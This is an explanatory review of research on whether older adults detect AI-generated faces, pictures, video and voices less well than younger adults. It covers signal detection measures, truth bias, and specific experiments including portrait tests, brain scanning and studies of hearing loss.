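# Age, generation and the ability to detect AI-generated images, voices and text

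## What is synthetic media, and how is the ability to detect it measured?

Synthetic media are pictures, video, audio or text made wholly or partly by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A deepfake is a synthetic picture, video or sound recording that depicts a real or invented person as if a camera or microphone had captured them. Most synthetic media is harmless, but some is used for fraud, propaganda or harassment. Since about 2018, psychologists and computer scientists have been testing how well people can distinguish synthetic media from real recordings and human-made content.

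People who grew up before the internet may be easier to fool with synthetic media than people who grew up with it. One well-known fraud uses a copy of a grandchild's voice to ask a grandparent for money. But the evidence on age comes from laboratory tasks, surveys and fraud records, which measure different things. Recognising a fake is a different skill from resisting a scam. A gap between 25-year-olds and 70-year-olds could come from ageing, from the generation people belong to, or from what the technology could do in the year of the test.

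### Pictures, video, voices and text

A forger can make a picture from a written sentence, and a photograph helps if the picture is of a particular person. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than three billion images a week with the company's image tools, and the newest model is better at preserving the subjects of a reference photo. Many older experiments used faces from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images, a second learns to distinguish them from photographs, and each improves in response to the other. Newer experiments often use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to leave a picture. Findings about faces from one type of model may not hold for faces from the other.

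A face-swap video puts one person's face on another's body, and a lip-sync video alters the mouth to fit new words. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed studies, none later than 2023, that relied almost entirely on these two techniques. Forgers can now make a fake video without any original footage. ElevenLabs offers a tool, described on its product page *Creatify Aurora 2.0*, that turns one photograph and one audio clip into a video of the person talking, blinking and gesturing.

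Synthetic speech may use a generic voice or a voice clone, which imitates a particular person. Text-to-speech software reads typed words aloud, while voice conversion makes a recording of one speaker sound like another. Some models that anyone can download now need only about three seconds of recorded speech to imitate a voice, which is shorter than a voicemail greeting.

Text is the easiest of the three to fake. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will write a restaurant review, a personal statement or a fake email from a bank when asked. Readers can't look for flaws in skin or breathing, as they can with images and voices. Authorship is also often mixed, because people draft a message themselves and have the model polish it. "AI-written" is therefore a less clear category than "AI-generated photograph", which matters when interpreting a study that reports people could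 not detect AI-written text.

### The detection task

In the most common experiment, a person sees or hears items one at a time and answers "real" or "AI" to each. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people this way on both faces and voices. Participants first studied a few labelled examples. In the face task, they then saw 40 faces, half photographs and half AI-generated, for 2.75 seconds each. After each face, they chose between "of a real person" and "artificially synthesized" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The voice task ran the same way, with 20 real speakers and clones of 20 others, and each clip played only once. Participants got 65% of the faces and 54% of the voices right.

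Other laboratories vary the details of the test, which affects the scores. Some allow "I don't know" as an answer, and some show a real item and a fake side by side. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, had 2,203 students rate 200 faces each on a scale from 1 (fake) to 10 (real), so answers can be marked right or wrong only after someone picks a cut-off. A few researchers play a clip without mentioning fakes, ask whether the viewer noticed anything, and count a detection only if the viewer brings up manipulation. Somoray and colleagues found detection rates from 0% to 83.5% with such indirect questions, compared with averages of roughly 58% to 75% where researchers asked directly.

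### Sensitivity and criterion

A "real or AI" task has four possible outcomes. Calling a fake "AI" is a hit, and calling it "real" is a miss. Calling a genuine item "AI" is a false alarm, and calling it "real" is a correct rejection. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are hits or correct rejections, so it does not show how many of the errors were misses and how many were false alarms.

Two readers can have the same accuracy but make different errors. Suppose each judges 100 fakes and 100 real items. Reader A catches 70 fakes and wrongly suspects 30 real items, while Reader B catches 50 fakes and wrongly suspects 10 real items. Both get 140 out of 200 right, a score of 70%.

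Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, pulls the two apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard account. Suppose that every item arouses some amount of suspicion. Fakes arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, because some photographs look odd and some fakes look fine. The reader answers "AI" whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. Two numbers then describe the reader. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average fake and the average real item. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold sits from the neutral point between them:

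d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% has a z of 0, a rate of 84% has a z of about 1, and a rate of 16% has a z of about −1.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z (hits) | z (false alarms) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
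| Reader A | 70% | 30% | 0.52 | −0.52 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Reader B | 50% | 10% | 0 | −1.28 | 70% | 1.28 | 0.64 |

A d′ of 0 means guessing, and a higher d′ means a better ability to tell real from fake. A c of 0 means no bias towards either answer. When fakes are the target, a positive c means a bias towards answering "real". B is therefore better than A at telling real from fake, but also more inclined to answer "real". If both saw pairs of items, one real and one fake, the theory predicts that A would pick out the fake about 77% of the time and B about 82%.

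B's tendency to trust is not necessarily a fault either. Experimenters usually make half of the items fake, but it is unlikely that half of anyone's phone calls are fake. If one item in a hundred were fake, A would still be right 70% of the time and B nearly 90%. B would still miss half of the fakes, so which reader is better off depends on how much harm a missed fake does.

The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for fakes and for real items, and researchers cannot check this with a plain "real or AI" task. If the assumption is wrong, d′ changes with a person's general tendency to answer "real" or "AI". Short tests make d′ a rough estimate for any one person, and they also make perfect scores more likely. Someone who catches 10 fakes out of 10 has a hit rate of 100%, whose z is infinite, so many researchers first add half a hit and one extra trial to the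 count (10.5 out of 11).

### Truth bias

Truth bias is the tendency to accept what one sees or hears as genuine unless there is a reason to doubt it. In a detection task it appears as a positive c when the fake is the target. Some researchers, including Ivory and colleagues, treat the real item as the target, which reverses the sign. Their published values of −0.24 for faces and −0.07 for voices therefore become +0.24 and +0.07 on the convention used in the table. Their participants leaned towards "real", more for faces than for voices. The video counts in Chen and Goh's *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) show a similar lean. Viewers caught 282 of 390 deepfakes and wrongly suspected 82 of 390 real clips, which gives a d′ of about 1.40 and a c of about 0.11.

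This tendency is probably stronger outside the laboratory, as Ivory and colleagues point out, because participants who have just read that some of the faces are fake are already on guard. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of recent studies, describes a small experiment that supports this, in which 21 women held text conversations with a human or a chatbot. Accuracy was 85% with a warning that the partner might be an AI and 52% without one. Few victims of real fraud get such a warning, though the sample is too small to give a reliable estimate of its effect.

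However, not every study finds a truth bias. *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 1,667 adults who had judged portraits one at a time, and found a c close to 0 in every age group. Listeners may even have become biased towards calling clips fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compared two rounds of an online listening game. In 2021 players caught 72.9% of the fake clips and accepted 72.7% of the real ones, while in 2026 they caught 71.2% and accepted only 64.1%.

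The players of 2026 seem to have been both more suspicious and worse at the task than the earlier players, which is unsurprising given that they faced 138 speech generators instead of 13. When the formulas are applied to Müller and Choong's percentages, d′ falls from about 1.21 to 0.92 and c moves from 0 to about −0.10, a slight lean towards "fake". Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before and have only grown more suspicious of everything, but if that were so, the players of 2026 would have caught about 80% of the fakes.

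### How well people do on average

The usual baseline is *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. It found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, but none of these four figures differs reliably from chance. The audio estimate rests on eight results and has a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 83%, so it is weak evidence that people are better at judging voices. The last search for papers took place in October 2024, and newer generators have since replaced the ones tested, so the figures are best read as a record of past performance.

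More recent syntheses have not changed the average much. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still images, with 13,197 participants, and found an average accuracy of 56.1%. This is above chance but barely useful. People did better on real faces than on fakes, as truth bias would predict. Ramos gathered 30 studies on text, images and voices published in 2025 and 2026, and judged them too dissimilar to pool. Of 34 accuracy estimates, only eight were clearly above chance, including all three for voices but only two of the 24 for text.

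That count somewhat understates people's ability to detect synthetic media. Ramos based the margin of error on the number of judges, and twelve of the studies had 21 judges or fewer. For example, two admissions raters identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result does not count as clearly above chance because there were only two of them.

In the portrait task, the 1,667 adults whose answers Kim and colleagues reanalysed averaged 85%, far above any pooled figure. They had practised with feedback, and the test was narrow, comparing photographs of faces with AI remakes of those same faces from two generators available in July 2025. The task was not trivially easy, since AI models given the same images scored between 58% and 93%. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may also be learning what synthetic pictures look like, but their data cannot test this.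 A statement that people "can" or "cannot" spot AI content means little without specifying the type of content, the year it was made and the instructions participants were given.

### Four meanings of "susceptible"

Researchers and journalists often write that some group is "susceptible" to deepfakes. The word can mean that its members fail to recognise a fake, that they believe its message, that they act on it, or that they lose money. One of these can easily happen without another. A grandmother who mistakes a cloned voice for her grandson's, then hangs up and rings his usual number, has failed to recognise the fake but lost no money. A man who suspects that a video is artificial may still believe what it claims about a politician.

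Most of the experiments above measure recognition. Some of those that Somoray and colleagues reviewed measured belief instead, by asking whether a public figure had really made the statement in a fake clip. The answers depend partly on whether the viewer agrees with the message. Kang and Valadez (2025), in *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, pooled 24 experiments on credibility, emotion and the intention to share. An intention to share is a step closer to action, but participants can state one without acting on it. Researchers cannot ethically defraud participants, so evidence about financial losses comes mainly from people who report a fraud, and their reports do not include the data needed to calculate d′.

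"Older adult" is no more precise. Studies and agencies start the category anywhere from 50 to 65, so a comparison is hard to use unless it states the ages. Much of the general evidence includes no older people. Ivory and colleagues included no one over 30, to keep hearing loss and cognitive ageing from affecting their results. Chen and Goh included no one over 40, and the students who rated faces for Pehlivanoglu and colleagues had an average age under 20. The portrait task included people up to age 69, which still leaves out everyone in their seventies and eighties.

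## Do older adults find AI-generated pictures harder to recognise?

In most experiments, older adults find AI-generated pictures harder to recognise than younger adults do, but the gap ranges from no reliable difference to more than 20 percentage points. Two experiments from 2026 show how much the results depend on the pictures. In the portrait task with the 85% average, accuracy fell steeply after age 40. In the other experiment, both younger and older people rated fake faces as more real than photographs, but the older group did so far more strongly.

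### Portraits made by 2025 systems

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 through a website between August 2025 and January 2026. The 210 portraits comprised 70 photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a public collection of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and two AI remakes of each photograph, one by OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and one by Google's Imagen 3. For each remake, Kim and Kim showed the photograph to the system, asked it to write a prompt that would recreate the picture, and gave that prompt back to the same system. They also covered the bottom-right corner of every picture with a small white patch so that participants couldn't rely on a stray mark there.

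Each participant judged four practice portraits with feedback, then 20 more without feedback: ten photographs, five portraits from ChatGPT-4o and five from Imagen 3. There was no time limit.

Accuracy was 0.607 percentage points lower for each extra year of age among the 1,330 people who used a phone, and 0.230 points lower among the 334 who used a computer. Over a 40-year age gap, that comes to about 24 points on a phone and 9 on a computer. This experiment is weak support for advising people to look at suspicious pictures on a bigger screen, though the advice may well be good. Participants chose their own device, and the few people over 40 who chose a computer may have been unusually comfortable with technology.

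A straight line also can't show whether the decline is steeper at some ages than at others. Kim and colleagues later broke the scores down by decade, using a public release of the same data that contains three extra participants for unknown reasons.

| Age | People | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 764 | 88.5% | 2.33 |
| 30–39 | 534 | 87.7% | 2.27 |
| 40–49 | 169 | 80.5% | 1.76 |
| 50–59 | 121 | 71.8% | 1.24 |
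| 60–69 | 79 | 65.9% | 0.87 |

People in their thirties did almost as well as people in their twenties, and the drop began with people in their forties. These d′ values predict that if participants had seen a photograph and a fake side by side, those in their twenties would have picked out the fake about 95% of the time, and those in their sixties about 73%.

Only 79 people were in their sixties, but the 95% interval for their accuracy, roughly 62% to 70%, is narrow enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the gap. Self-selection is a bigger worry. Invitations spread through online communities and social media, and the only rewards were a score and a playful title. The people over 60 who joined were probably more used to being online than most of their age group. If so, the true gap is wider than the table shows.

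Accuracy also depended on the generator. Phone users detected 88% of the Imagen 3 portraits and 80% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits, and their accuracy fell faster with age on the ChatGPT-4o portraits (0.756 points per year of age, against 0.479 for Imagen 3). Among computer users, accuracy on Imagen 3 portraits hardly fell with age. Older phone users took longer to answer, so haste doesn't explain the decline. Self-rated confidence and exposure to AI images statistically account for only part of it.

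Kim and Kim also found that among phone users in their fifties, women scored 7.7 points below men, and among those in their sixties, 16.0 points below. There was no reliable difference at younger ages. Men and women reported looking for much the same clues. Computer users showed no such gap, but too few of them were older for this to mean much. The 16-point figure comes from fewer than 80 people who followed a shared link, and another sample could easily produce a different result.

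### Faces rated more real than photographs

In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared 61 people aged 18 to 37 with 86 people aged 60 to 89, whose average age was 72. Participants viewed 80 faces while lying in a brain scanner. Half were photographs from FFHQ, and half came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network from NVIDIA. Participants rated each face on a scale from "100% fake" to "100% real", which the researchers converted to scores from −5 to 5.

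The younger group rated photographs 0.18 on average and the older group rated them 0.17, so neither group reliably placed them on the "real" side of the scale. The younger group rated fakes 0.43 on average and the older group rated them 1.28. Both groups therefore rated fakes as more real than photographs, the younger group by 0.25 points and the older group by 1.11.

This is an example of hyperrealism, in which people judge some AI-generated faces to be real more often than photographs of real people. Poor health or schooling is unlikely to explain why the effect was stronger in the older group. Washburn and colleagues screened the older participants for cognitive impairment and excluded people with serious neurological conditions. The older participants also had almost two more years of education than the younger ones.

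The usual explanation of hyperrealism is that AI-generated faces are more typical than real ones. According to face-space theory, people compare each new face with a mental average of the faces they have seen. Faces close to that average are easier to process and seem more familiar and trustworthy than distinctive faces. A generator trained on thousands of photographs reproduces common features more readily than rare ones, so its faces tend to be close to the average. Viewers then take the feeling of familiarity as a sign that the person is real. Older adults rely more on familiarity in general, which is one reason Washburn and colleagues expected the effect to grow with age.

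Some independent evidence supports this explanation. Dunn, White and colleagues, in *Too good to be true*, report that AI faces are more average than real ones and that super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, notice this. The super-recognisers outscored typical participants by 15%. Most people seem to look for something else. Gilbert (2026), in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, writes of the same research that many still rely on outdated visual cues. If so, the averageness that helps super-recognisers spot an AI face can make other people more likely to think it is real.

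However, attractive AI faces are not always mistaken for real ones. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) showed 54 people aged 21 to 50 photographs of real faces and faces from a commercial generator. Participants rated the AI faces as more attractive (4.58 against 3.55 on a seven-point scale), yet they sorted both kinds with about 65% accuracy and no bias towards either answer. They also remembered the AI faces better than the real ones, whereas earlier work on hyperrealism had described AI faces as less memorable. Washburn and colleagues did not measure how average or familiar their own faces looked, so their data do not test the explanation, especially the part about age.

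Washburn and colleagues used brain scans to look for a mechanism, focusing on the anterior insula, a region deep inside the brain that responds to things that stand out, including untrustworthy faces. Among the 126 people with usable scans, the region was less active when a person rated a face as more real, and for fakes than for photographs. The researchers had predicted that both patterns would be stronger in older people, but neither was.

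They suggest that the insula may be less sensitive in old age, because the older group showed a larger difference in ratings than the younger group but not a larger difference in brain activity. That is possible, but they would have counted the opposite result as support for their original prediction, so the scans are a weak test of the idea. The activity may also result from the judgement rather than cause it. In a wider search of the brain, some visual areas responded more strongly to fakes than to photographs, and this difference was larger in the younger group. This may be a more promising explanation, since it would mean that the age groups differ in how they see the face.

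### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments took their photographs from FFHQ, so the most likely source of the disagreement is the fakes. StyleGAN2 was trained on FFHQ, so its faces tend to have the same lighting and framing as the photographs shown alongside them. ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 generated portraits from a written description, and many of these apparently had a recognisable look. Participants in the portrait game most often reported using a painting-like appearance and the texture of skin or fabric as clues. Phone users who reported using texture scored 4 points higher than otherwise similar people who did not.

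Washburn and colleagues also chose their fakes by hand from a much larger pool and removed those with obvious flaws, while Kim and Kim used one remake of each photograph from each system. People in other studies have also struggled to detect faces from the StyleGAN family. According to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*, untrained people with typical face-recognition ability caught only 31% of the fakes made with StyleGAN3, a later version.

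Carefully chosen images from a recent generator can also bring accuracy close to guessing. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) assembled 120 deliberately difficult pictures, a mix of photographs and carefully chosen counterparts from the image generator Midjourney. The 165 people who took the test averaged 54% accuracy. Newer generators are therefore not necessarily easier to catch, especially since fraudsters have every reason to pick the best fakes.

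Other differences between the experiments probably matter less. Washburn and colleagues replaced the background of every picture with plain grey, which removed any clues in it. But Sulimani and colleagues removed even more, cropping the faces to an oval without hair and converting them to greyscale, and participants still got about 65% right.

Viewing time may matter less than it first appears. In the scanner, each face stayed on screen for six seconds, and participants answered during the last three. The portrait game had no time limit, but phone users spent only about three seconds on a typical fake. The deadline in the scanner may have put more pressure on the older group, but the software recorded missed answers as the midpoint of the scale. This would have lowered the older group's ratings of fakes and made the effect look smaller.

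The results also come in different units, with some given as average ratings and others as shares of correct answers. A few very convincing faces can raise the average rating for all the fakes. The younger group's difference of 0.25 points on a scale ten points wide may reflect little more than guessing, but the older group's difference of 1.11 points is harder to dismiss as guessing.

Recruitment probably affected the age gap more than the overall level. Washburn and colleagues found people through mailings, newspaper and radio advertisements and talks at events for senior citizens, and gave them a $150 gift card. Their older group was therefore less likely than the portrait game's to consist of keen internet users, and it was also older. But recruitment does not explain why participants in their twenties rated fakes above photographs.

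The age gaps differ in kind. In the portrait game, older people were worse at separating fakes from photographs. In the scanner, older people's average ratings of fakes and photographs were further apart than those of the young. The ratings would have been closer together if older people had merely noticed less of a difference. Older viewers were therefore responding to something about the StyleGAN2 faces, which they took as a sign of a real person.

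One possible explanation for both results is that typical faces seem real to viewers of every age, but younger viewers more often notice a flaw that breaks the impression. Older viewers would then tend to judge hand-picked StyleGAN2 faces as real. They would also do worse with ChatGPT-4o portraits, where visible flaws are the main clue. Testing this would require showing both sets of fakes to the same people, which neither team did.

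### Landscapes and edited photographs

Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, asked 104 German-speaking adults to judge 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Half were photographs and the rest came from five image generators. Participants got 63.7% right overall, and the odds of a correct answer fell by 12% with each step up through five age brackets (95% interval 3% to 20%). Because the pictures had no people in them, how typical a face looks can't explain this age gap.

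People aged 18 to 24 averaged a raw score of 32.6 correct answers out of 50, and people aged 55 to 64 averaged 29.4. Only ten people were in the oldest bracket, and nobody was older than 64, so this is weak evidence about old age. Detection varied much more between image generators than between the youngest and oldest participants. Participants caught 87% of the pictures from Kolors and 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev.

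Age made no reliable difference in an experiment by Pocol and colleagues, summarised by Högemann and colleagues, in which 260 people judged 20 pictures. However, *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images* links older age to a greater chance of accepting AI-enhanced pictures of dental patients as real. Overall, 63% of participants made that mistake.

An age gap had also appeared with photographs edited by hand. In *Investigating age-related differences in ability to distinguish between original and manipulated images*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2022) started with 93,002 people who had taken an online test. They selected all 5,291 who were aged 60 to 75 and matched them with equal numbers aged 15 to 30 and 31 to 59. Each person judged ten everyday scenes, five of them altered, for instance by smoothing a face, adding rubbish bins or moving a shadow.

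Sensitivity was 0.61 in the young group, 0.60 in the middle group and 0.45 in the older group. When participants had to point to the altered area, the older group was right 8 percentage points less often than the young group. Age made no reliable difference to how long people took. Comparing colour and brightness across the picture helped, but older participants were less likely to report doing it. They were more likely to report checking the shadows, which did not help.

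This gap in d′ of 0.16 is much smaller than the gap of 1.46 between people in their twenties and people in their sixties in the portrait game. The main reason may be that young people could barely detect the edits either, so older people could not do much worse. The middle group did well, but its average age was 41, so its average result could easily hide a decline among people in their fifties.

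### Are older adults simply more trusting?

A simple explanation for this is that people become more trusting with age. If so, older people have a stronger truth bias, and their criterion should be higher while their sensitivity stays the same. They should miss more fakes but also accept more genuine photographs.

Results from the portrait game contradict this. The criterion was close to 0 from the twenties to the sixties, while d′ fell by more than half. With those values, someone in their sixties would mistake about one real photograph in three for an AI-generated image, compared with one in eight for someone in their twenties. Older participants also mistook more AI-generated images for real photographs.

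The results for edited photographs show a similar pattern. Every group in Nightingale and colleagues' experiment tended to answer "manipulated", and the older group did so slightly more, with a criterion of −0.28 against −0.24 for the young. Older people caught almost as many of the altered pictures as the young did (67% against 69%), but they also called more of the untouched ones manipulated (52% against 48%).

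In *Detection of AI-Generated Images*, a conference abstract on 190 people, Velazquez, Flores-Cruz and Roque (2024) found a larger difference of this kind. Participants aged 60 to 89 had a false-alarm rate of 43%, against 31% for those aged 18 to 39, and caught no more of the AI-generated pictures. Velazquez and colleagues suggest that this extra suspicion may protect older people, but it is hard to see how, because more false alarms without more hits means worse discrimination. They also report no age difference in correct rejections, which is odd, since the two rates should add up to 100%. A fuller report is needed before anyone relies on these numbers.

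Greater trust among older adults doesn't fit the results of the brain-scanner experiment either. If the older group were more trusting, they should have given higher ratings to everything, but they rated photographs almost exactly as the younger group did.

All of these participants knew that some of the pictures were fake, so a detection task is a poor test of everyday trust. Alberts and Castel (2025) didn't tell participants that any faces were artificial in *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults*. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), they asked 96 people aged 18 to 29 and 96 people aged 54 to 81 to rate how trustworthy 36 faces looked, from 0 to 10. Half were photographs and half were artificial versions of photographs, made with a program called FaceGen.

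Younger adults gave real faces an average trust rating of 4.97 and artificial faces 3.83. Older adults gave them 5.39 and 5.14, a difference that could be due to chance. Older adults were more trusting overall, and the gap between the age groups was wider for artificial faces. Both groups gave lower ratings to faces that the researchers had labelled as belonging to scammers, and older adults remembered the labels about as well as younger adults did.

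Older viewers may not have noticed that some faces were artificial, or they may have noticed and not minded. Alberts and Castel think the first explanation is more credible, because other researchers have found that young and old people are similarly distrustful of faces labelled "computer-generated". But Alberts and Castel did not ask participants which faces were artificial or check their eyesight. Older people may therefore be more trusting when nobody has mentioned fakes, even though trust does not explain their lower scores in detection tasks.

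Young people's distrust may not extend to more lifelike fakes. FaceGen makes computer-graphics faces, which are much less lifelike than those from modern generators. In an earlier experiment that Sulimani and colleagues describe, people rated StyleGAN2 faces as 7.7% more trustworthy than real ones.

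## Does age matter for detecting fake video?

Older adults are probably somewhat worse at recognising fake video, but the evidence is more limited than it is for pictures. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, found that older people were more likely to identify a deepfake. Doss, Mondschein and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, found that they were less likely to. A review cited by Washburn and colleagues found no consistent relation with age. Both 2023 experiments used fakes that are now old, but they still show how the design of a test can create or reverse an age difference.

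### One deepfake of Tom Cruise

Lewis and colleagues recruited 1,093 adults in the United Kingdom, with an average age of about 45, and randomly divided them into three groups. Everyone first watched a minute of an interview with the actor Tom Cruise to get used to how he looks and talks. They then watched five more clips of him, which were all genuine for one group. For the other two groups, the fourth clip was a deepfake by the visual-effects artist Chris Ume.

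The researchers gave two groups no warning and asked them afterwards whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. Among those who had seen only genuine clips, 34.1% said yes, compared with 32.9% of those who had seen the deepfake.

The third group, 365 people, read a short explanation of deepfakes and a warning that they would see five videos of Cruise, "at least one of which is a deepfake video". They selected every clip they thought was fake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake alone, while 45% selected more than one clip. Among those who selected a single clip, 39.3% chose the deepfake, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

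In this warned group, the chance of success was 3.3 percentage points higher for each additional ten years of age (95% interval roughly 0.6 to 6.0 points). Confidence and prior awareness of deepfakes made no reliable difference.

However, the scoring favours people who select few clips, because anyone who identified the deepfake but also selected a genuine clip failed. Suppose two viewers both have a sensitivity (d′) of 1. If one has no bias and the other leans towards "real" with a criterion of 0.5, the first will pass about 16% of the time and the second about 25%. Older viewers could therefore have scored higher just by being less suspicious.

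In the unwarned groups, younger viewers seemed more suspicious whether or not the video was fake. Each extra ten years of age was associated with a drop of 5.3 percentage points in the chance of reporting anything odd. Among people who saw only genuine clips, 44% of the younger half reported something odd, compared with 23% of the older half.

A single fake is also too little to support a general claim about age. Older people may have been better at spotting deepfakes in general or only this one, and recruiting more participants would not show which. Cruise has been famous since the 1980s, so older viewers have had longer to learn his face, although self-rated familiarity with him did not predict success.

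### Four clips about climate change

Doss and colleagues tested 761 adults, 740 school principals and 642 teachers from nationally representative panels in the United States, along with 805 middle-school pupils and 87 university students. Each person watched four clips of 10 to 15 seconds, one of each of four public figures who had spoken about climate change. Each clip was either authentic or a deepfake in which the speaker argued the opposite of their real view. Participants could answer that a clip was definitely or probably fake, that it was definitely or probably real, or that they could not tell.

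Among adults and teachers, each extra year of age was associated with a 0.6-percentage-point lower chance of identifying a deepfake, or 24 points over 40 years. But this figure measures how much worse people did on deepfakes than on authentic clips. The same result could appear if older people were more likely to call any clip real, even if they were just as able to tell deepfakes from authentic clips.

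The gap between adults and pupils seems to be mostly of this kind. The adults, whose average age was 53, correctly identified 46% of the deepfakes and about 57% of the authentic clips. The pupils, whose average age was under 13, correctly identified about 58% of the deepfakes and 50% of the authentic clips. Averaged over both kinds of clip, accuracy was about 52% for the adults and 54% for the pupils.

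If the same holds between younger and older adults, the two 2023 experiments barely conflict. Older viewers in both would be more reluctant to call a video fake, which would raise their results under Lewis and colleagues' scoring but lower them under Doss and colleagues' estimate. That would differ from the portrait game, where the criterion hardly changed with age.

The results also varied greatly by speaker. Adults were 39 points less likely to be right about the deepfake of Richard Lindzen, a retired professor of meteorology, than about his authentic clip. The average gap across all four speakers was 11 points, so the other three must have averaged close to zero. An experiment with only the Lindzen clips would have made adults look far more gullible.

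### A mixed feed of pictures, sound and video

The best evidence on people over 65 comes from *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,276 people in North America, about a fifth of whom were 65 or older. The researchers had participants scroll down a page of items, as on social media, and reminded them to browse at their usual speed. They didn't tell participants how many items were synthetic or whether their answers were right. The clips lasted five or six seconds, and many were in foreign languages.

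Average accuracy was 51.2%. It was 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound. The score for video with sound may understate participants' performance, because they had to choose among four answers for those clips (both tracks real, only the picture fake, only the sound fake, or both fake). Participants showed a strong truth bias, correctly identifying 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of the synthetic ones.

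Older participants were less accurate with every type of media, but age accounted for only 4% of the variation in people's scores. Cooke and colleagues report a slope of −56.64, which cannot be percentage points per year. If they predicted age from accuracy rather than accuracy from age, the slope implies that accuracy falls by about 0.07 percentage points per year, or 3 points over 40 years. A decline that small is plausible when average accuracy is so close to chance.

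Sound seems to matter more than the overall figure suggests. When Cooke and colleagues tested people on the same video clips, accuracy was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without. Accuracy fell most steeply with age for audio and for video with sound. Video with sound was the type of media that younger people judged most accurately and older people least accurately.

Cooke and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Hearing loss is common in old age and often goes untreated. Older people also rely more on combining what they see with what they hear, which makes them more prone to illusions when the two do not match. Both ideas are reasonable, but the experiment did not test participants' hearing. All the synthetic items were made before 2024.

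### What hearing adds

*What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested hearing directly. The researchers showed each of 80 people 30 clips of politicians and newscasters talking to the camera, without captions. Fifteen clips were authentic, two had only a fake voice, four had only a fake picture, and nine had both.

| Group | People | Authentic clips accepted | Fake voice only, caught | Fake picture only, caught | Both fake, caught |
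|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 31 | 88.8% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Hard of hearing | 15 | 71.1% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 85.9% |
| Cochlear implant users | 17 | 73.3% | 79.4% | 85.3% | 84.3% |
| Deaf | 17 | 66.7% | 41.2% | 86.8% | 85.0% |

Deaf participants judged clips in which only the voice was fake much as they judged authentic ones, presumably because they could not hear the voice. When the picture was fake too, they detected the fakes about as well as hearing people did.

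The hard-of-hearing group seems to have identified fake voices as often as hearing people did, but they also called 29% of the authentic clips fake, compared with 11% for the hearing group. Given both rates, their sensitivity to fake voices was about 1.8, compared with 2.5 for hearing participants. The estimate is rough because it is based on 30 judgements of fake voices.

Hearing loss in old age is often mild or moderate, so the hard-of-hearing group is the closest comparison. If the result applies to people whose hearing declines with age, they will wrongly doubt more genuine videos, and they may miss more fakes in which only the voice has changed. Doss and colleagues found a different error in older adults, who had most trouble with the deepfakes, so hearing loss alone is unlikely to explain the age gap.

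People who have lived with hearing loss for decades may have learned to get more from a speaker's face than people who lose their hearing at 70. Pasternak and colleagues grouped participants by hearing rather than age, and recruited partly through university mailing lists and campus fliers. It would be more informative to test older people whose hearing has been measured, with and without their hearing aids.

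### What people over 55 look for

Two projects have asked older viewers how they judge a video. In one, *Understanding strategies employed by seniors in identifying deepfakes*, Tang, Goh and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 people aged 55 to 70. The interviewees said they checked how the person looked, other things in the picture, and the sound. They also said they drew on their own knowledge and consulted outside sources.

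Huang, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Through the eyes of seniors*, had 30 people aged 55 and over keep a diary about deepfakes for three weeks. The researchers sorted the participants' detection strategies into four types, based on a video's source, endorsement by others, media quality and content. Participants often combined three types, and they used more combinations as the weeks went on. Keeping the diary probably encouraged this, and using more strategies does not necessarily mean making fewer mistakes.

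Younger adults also combine clues. Chen and Goh gave viewers aged 21 to 40 a checklist of visual, audio and knowledge-based clues, and the viewers ticked at least one of each kind in about 80% of their judgements of deepfakes. Viewers who relied on a person's appearance, such as irregularities in the face, were right about 84% of the deepfakes, while those who relied on production quality were right about 48%. It is unclear whether the same clues work for people over 55.

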